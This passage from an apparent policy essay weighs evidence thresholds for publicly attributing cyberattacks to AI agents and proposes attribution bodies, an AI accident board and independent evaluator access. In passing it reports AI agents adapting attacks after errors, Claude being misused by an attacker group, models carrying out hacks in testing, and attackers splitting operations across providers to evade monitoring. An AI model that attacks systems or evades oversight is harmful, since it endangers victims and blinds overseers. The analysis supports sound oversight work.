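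Another objection is that collecting publishable evidence slows deterrence. CrowdStrike accused Russia in June 2016, but the US government didn't do so until weeks before the November election, and it didn't indict Russian intelligence officers until July 2018. Eichensehr argues that this is a reason to have many accusers, so that the public doesn't have to wait for the most hesitant one. She accepts that her rule might reduce the number of accusations, but thinks a few credible accusations are better than many doubtful ones. She is right if the lost accusations are mostly false, but a rule about publication blocks the accusations that are hardest to demonstrate, and some of those will be true. She also concedes that states with less technical skill would find it harder to comply.

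### Warnings before anyone knows the cause

People who favour early disclosure argue that potential victims need a warning before an investigation is finished. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for alerts about AI agents so that organisations can report threats faster and more consistently.

Officials can avoid most of the conflict with Eichensehr's proposal by issuing the warning and the accusation as separate documents. Her rule doesn't cover an alert that names no particular state, and she points out that defenders can use indicators of compromise without knowing which state was behind an attack.

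A claim that AI was involved can be useful to defenders. A hospital that expects an AI agent should know that if it blocks one route, the attacker may read the error message and try another. A warning may therefore have to mention AI while the evidence is still thin, and it can do so honestly by saying that AI was "possibly" involved.

### A standard that depends on the use

A fourth position ties the standard to the statement's likely consequences. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to international law in cyberspace, says that a state needs more confidence in its evidence when the breach is graver, because the law then permits stronger responses. Eichensehr notes that the manual also mentions a difficulty with this approach, which is that the victims of the most severe attacks may be the least able to collect good evidence. She objects that such a scale gives guidance for extreme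 cases but little for the ordinary ones in between. She would combine it with her requirement, which would set the minimum for every accusation.

A simple rule from decision theory can fill in the middle of the scale. It needs three quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the claim is true;
- *W*, the cost of making the claim if it is wrong;
- *S*, the cost of staying silent if it is true.

Speaking goes badly only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Silence goes badly only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is *p* × *S*. It is better to speak when

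*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *S*).

If a wrong claim does nine times as much harm as silence, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. It falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, if silence does nine times as much harm as a wrong claim. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a figure on either harm. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10 / 11, about 91%.

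The hospital's investigators put the probability that an AI agent chose the commands at 67% under one base rate and 40% under another. Both figures are well above 10%, so the hospital can warn others about a possible agent, and well below 90%, so it should not accuse anyone of running one. The choice of base rate matters only for statements with a threshold between 40% and 67%.

### What the rule leaves out

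The rule assumes the hospital must either blame AI or say nothing, but it can also say "we are investigating whether AI was involved". Each wording carries different potential harms, so a cautious statement may meet the rule even if a blunt one doesn't.

The threshold rule also ignores the value of waiting. Suppose officials are 80% sure of a claim that would do 3 units of harm if wrong, and silence would do 1 unit of harm if the claim is true. The threshold is 75%, so under the rule they should speak, with an expected harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. But if an AI company's logs will settle the matter in a week, and a week's delay does 0.2 units of harm if the claim is true, waiting has an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so they should wait despite being above the threshold.

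Lost credibility is easy to leave out of *W*. If a government has to withdraw an accusation, people may ignore its next warning, even if it is correct. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article on deterrence, argues that the United States wins no allies by punishing parties that may be innocent. A long silence can also damage credibility, as Anthropic found when the Philadelphia police learned about the false tip after 81 days.

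A wrong accusation can also harm the accused more than the accuser. A minister who wrongly blames a company may face a week of criticism, while the company may lose customers for years. The rule works only if *W* includes the harm to the accused, which the person deciding whether to speak has little incentive to count.

Finally, a speaker has to apply the rule to everything a sentence asserts. "Company X's AI agent attacked the hospital on its own and shut down the laboratory" contains all five claims if listeners also take it to mean that Company X is to blame. If the first claim is 90% likely, and each of the others is 90% likely when the ones before it are true, the probability that the whole sentence is right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A spokeswoman who is fairly sure of each claim could therefore still have a 41% chance of saying something false.

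### Five claims, four uses

No government or standards body has adopted the thresholds below. They combine the four positions with the decision rule, and someone who weighs the downsides differently will get different numbers. They apply to claims stated as fact.

| Claim | Technical warning | Public explanation | Sanctions or prosecution | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | 10% | 75% | 90%, if the case depends on it | Rarely matters |
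| It acted autonomously | Leave out | 75% | 90%, if intent is disputed | 95%, if a contractor ran it |
| Which system it was | 25% for a tool; name no company | 90% | 95% | Rarely matters |
| Who is responsible | Leave out | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| It caused the harm | 10% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| *What to publish* | *Indicators of compromise* | *The kinds of evidence and the gaps in it* | *Enough for others to cross-check* | *The same, after an outsider's review* |

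The numbers in the warning column are low because a mistaken warning usually wastes only a few hours of a technician's time. But a warning still shouldn't state a 10% possibility as fact, so it needs a word such as "possibly". Most defenders can act without knowing who is responsible, and an early guess can do lasting harm.

The main distinction in public explanations is between claims that describe what happened and claims that name someone. Wrongly saying that AI was involved misleads the public and may distort budgets, which justifies a 75% threshold. Naming the wrong party has the same effects and also harms that party.

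The standards in the third column are stricter than those in American law. Eichensehr explains that US prosecutors need only probable cause to indict, and the Treasury needs only a "reasonable basis" to impose sanctions. Courts seldom test these accusations against foreign hackers, because the accused don't appear. She argues that evidence good enough to charge an individual may not be good enough to accuse a government. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 2007, holding that the charges in an indictment are only one party's allegations and generally carry no weight as proof.

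Retaliation depends mostly on who was responsible and what harm they caused. A foreign army that shuts down a hospital has broken the law whether it used an AI agent or a script. Autonomy matters mainly when a private contractor's agent may have gone beyond the government's orders. The numbers are high because international law allows countermeasures only against the responsible state, as Eichensehr's *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* notes. A government under continuing attack could argue for less than 99%, since doing nothing would do it more harm. Analysts can't reliably tell 95% from 99%, so in practice the last column requires several independent kinds of evidence and no plausible rival explanation.

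Past statements only partly meet the standards in the table. Burnham's "does indicate" was reasonable if his advisers thought AI involvement at least likely, but "we are confirming" needed a higher probability and some description of the evidence. The sheriff at Oldsmar could have warned other water plants on the first day to check their remote access, but he had no basis for announcing "a bad actor". Anthropic could have described GTG-1002's use of Claude, but before naming China it would have had to publish the infrastructure evidence or wait until another company confirmed the match.

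Following the table can also slow the public response when the suspect is in fact responsible. Officials in Minnesota judged it "likely" that Iranian state hackers had attacked the state's water utilities. On the American scale that means 55–80%, below the 90% needed to name a culprit as fact. The officials could have told the utilities privately, or said publicly that Iran was the likely culprit and explained why. But headline writers often drop the word "likely", so a qualified accusation needs almost as much care, and time, as a plain one.

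### A model statement

On Monday afternoon, the hospital might publish this:

> Between 1:10 and 4:00 on Sunday morning, someone or something encrypted nearly all the files on our network. Our logs show commands arriving every few seconds. After one login failed, the next commands responded to the error message. Our staff shut down the laboratory system at 2:00 as a precaution, which is why we cancelled today's tests. The rest of this statement is our interpretation. These commands almost certainly caused the encryption. We have high confidence in that judgement because two separate sets of records show the same sequence. An AI agent likely chose the commands, but we have low confidence in this because we have seen only our own logs and do not know how common such attacks are. If it was an agent, there is a roughly even chance that nobody was approving its actions. Our confidence in that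 is also low, since approvals would not appear in our logs. We have too little evidence to estimate which AI system, if any, was involved or who is responsible. The code contains comments in Russian, which anyone could have added. A person running a script, and stepping in when it failed, could have left the same traces. We are also checking whether software we use did this by mistake. Session records from an AI company could change our conclusions. We will publish an update by noon on Friday, even if we have learned nothing new. If we find an error, we will correct it here, give the date and leave the original wording visible. Other hospitals can find the file signatures below.

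Each judgement has its likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires of American analysts. The hospital discloses that its own software may be involved, as it must, but doesn't name the contractor because it doesn't yet have enough evidence to accuse a particular company. The fixed date for an update matters because, without a follow-up, a dramatic first statement goes uncorrected, as happened for two years at Oldsmar.

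Few reporters will quote all of this, so the spokeswoman needs a version that is short enough to quote in full and accurate on its own: "We think AI was probably involved, but we aren't sure, and we don't know who was behind it."

### An international attribution body

A careful statement still leaves readers relying on the speaker's honesty. Long before AI agents, several organisations proposed an international body to investigate cyberattacks independently. Eichensehr compares three of the proposals.

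| Proposal | Members | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | Governments | Agree on who was responsible, hear the accused state and rule on damages |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Analyse the technical evidence and sometimes publish it, with possible peer review |
| RAND, 2017 | Companies, academics and policy experts, but no governments | Investigate major attacks and publish the findings |

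Microsoft modelled its body on the International Atomic Energy Agency and wanted experts from at least the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Three of those members, Russia, China and the United States, often accuse one another.

RAND's *Stateless Attribution* excludes governments from its proposed consortium because they often refuse to share evidence and might steer investigators away from their own operations. The Internet Governance Project compares this to the reasons for running the internet independently of states. But an organisation without governments may lack the intelligence needed for the hardest cases, and RAND accepted that its consortium would sometimes have to say it could not reach a conclusion.

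Funding is also a problem. RAND suggested that charitable foundations or large technology companies might pay for the consortium. Microsoft funded RAND's study. If it also funded the consortium, critics could question any finding about an attack that used Microsoft's products. An AI company would have a more direct conflict of interest, since investigators would often need its logs to decide whether its model was involved.

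RAND's consortium would have acted at the victim's request, which would have given it access to the victim's machines. But the victim can't consent to sharing a developer's records, and none of the three proposals, all written before AI agents, addresses this problem.

Eichensehr supports an international body that would work alongside governments, firms and researchers. If it replaced them, every attribution would depend on one organisation's reputation, and major powers might refuse to take part. Her cross-checking rule would also make such a body less necessary, because anyone with the skills could test an accusation. That is less true for AI, because many firms can analyse a malware sample but only people with access can read a developer's logs.

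### An accident board for AI

An accident board could have legal powers that a voluntary consortium lacks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems after their release, draws on aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. It warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators to politicise them. It also cites a proposal to improve the EU's reporting system by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators.

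DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November that members of both US parties had proposed such a board after a series of technology outages. A similar US body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was created in 2022. It brought together officials and industry executives but could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025, the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

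That history suggests a new board would need the power to demand session records and to order companies to preserve both those records and the version of the model involved, since a developer can alter or retire a model within weeks. Its members should have fixed terms, so that ministers can't end an awkward inquiry by dismissing them. Public funding would carry the least risk of a conflict of interest, but a compulsory levy on AI developers could also work if they had no say in the budget or the choice of investigators.

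The board would also need rules on secrecy. It could withhold victims' details and working attack methods but still publish how many actions it examined, how it counted human approvals and what it concluded about each of the five claims. A few members with security clearance could review classified evidence and state whether it supports the government's wording. This would help where Eichensehr's rule works badly, though the public would still have to trust the reviewers.

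Such a board couldn't examine every case, whereas the NTSB examines every civil aviation accident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and it proposes some. A board could use similar criteria to choose its cases. Such criteria could also help a government decide when to warn others privately, which it can do long before it has enough evidence for an accusation.

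Congress may hold its own inquiries in the meantime. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies after models carried out hacks during testing. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes a new group of 26 members, seven of them Republicans, that wants to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to respond to AI security incidents. Congressional committees can compel testimony, which the old review board could not. But their members also have to win elections, so committees are better suited to getting records released than to judging what the records prove.

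### Outsiders with access

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on controlling AI agents, explains that the EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can issue an alert about a dangerous model but can't demand access to it unless the European Commission intervenes first. The article calls for outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models, contest findings and get answers from the regulator. The Future Society's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) argues that existing ways of sharing information about cross-border AI risks are inadequate, and recommends a legal right of access to incident data.

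Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees and a right to publish. That right would remove one weakness of earlier reviews, including METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI, in which the company could redact the published text. Evaluators already inside could also start on the first day of an incident, when records are complete and staff remember what they did. But evaluators who stay for a long time can grow close to the company, so they should rotate, and someone other than the company should choose and pay them.

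Even full access to one company may not be enough. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers can split an operation among several models and providers so that nobody sees all of it. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI companies, cloud platforms and others would pool signs of malicious agents. The exchange could support technical warnings within hours and check whether two companies' records describe the same attack, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did by chance. Most of its evidence would probably stay confidential, so it would do less to convince a sceptical public.

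Public records of incidents could also improve. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database with fields for how an agent failed, who controlled it and how much agency it had, which most existing databases leave out or make optional. These fields would keep analysts from counting a chatbot's bad advice alongside an agent's attack. But the registry relies on public sources, so it repeats their mistakes. It would be more useful if each entry also recorded who had checked each claim and when it was last corrected.

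Companies and governments can act without waiting for new laws. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes from past crises that responses work best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. An AI company could sign an agreement with an outside reviewer now, covering access, payment, redactions and the right to publish. The hospital could require its IT provider by contract to keep the backup agent's session records for a year and hand them over after an incident. Both agreements would be much harder to negotiate once an incident has begun.
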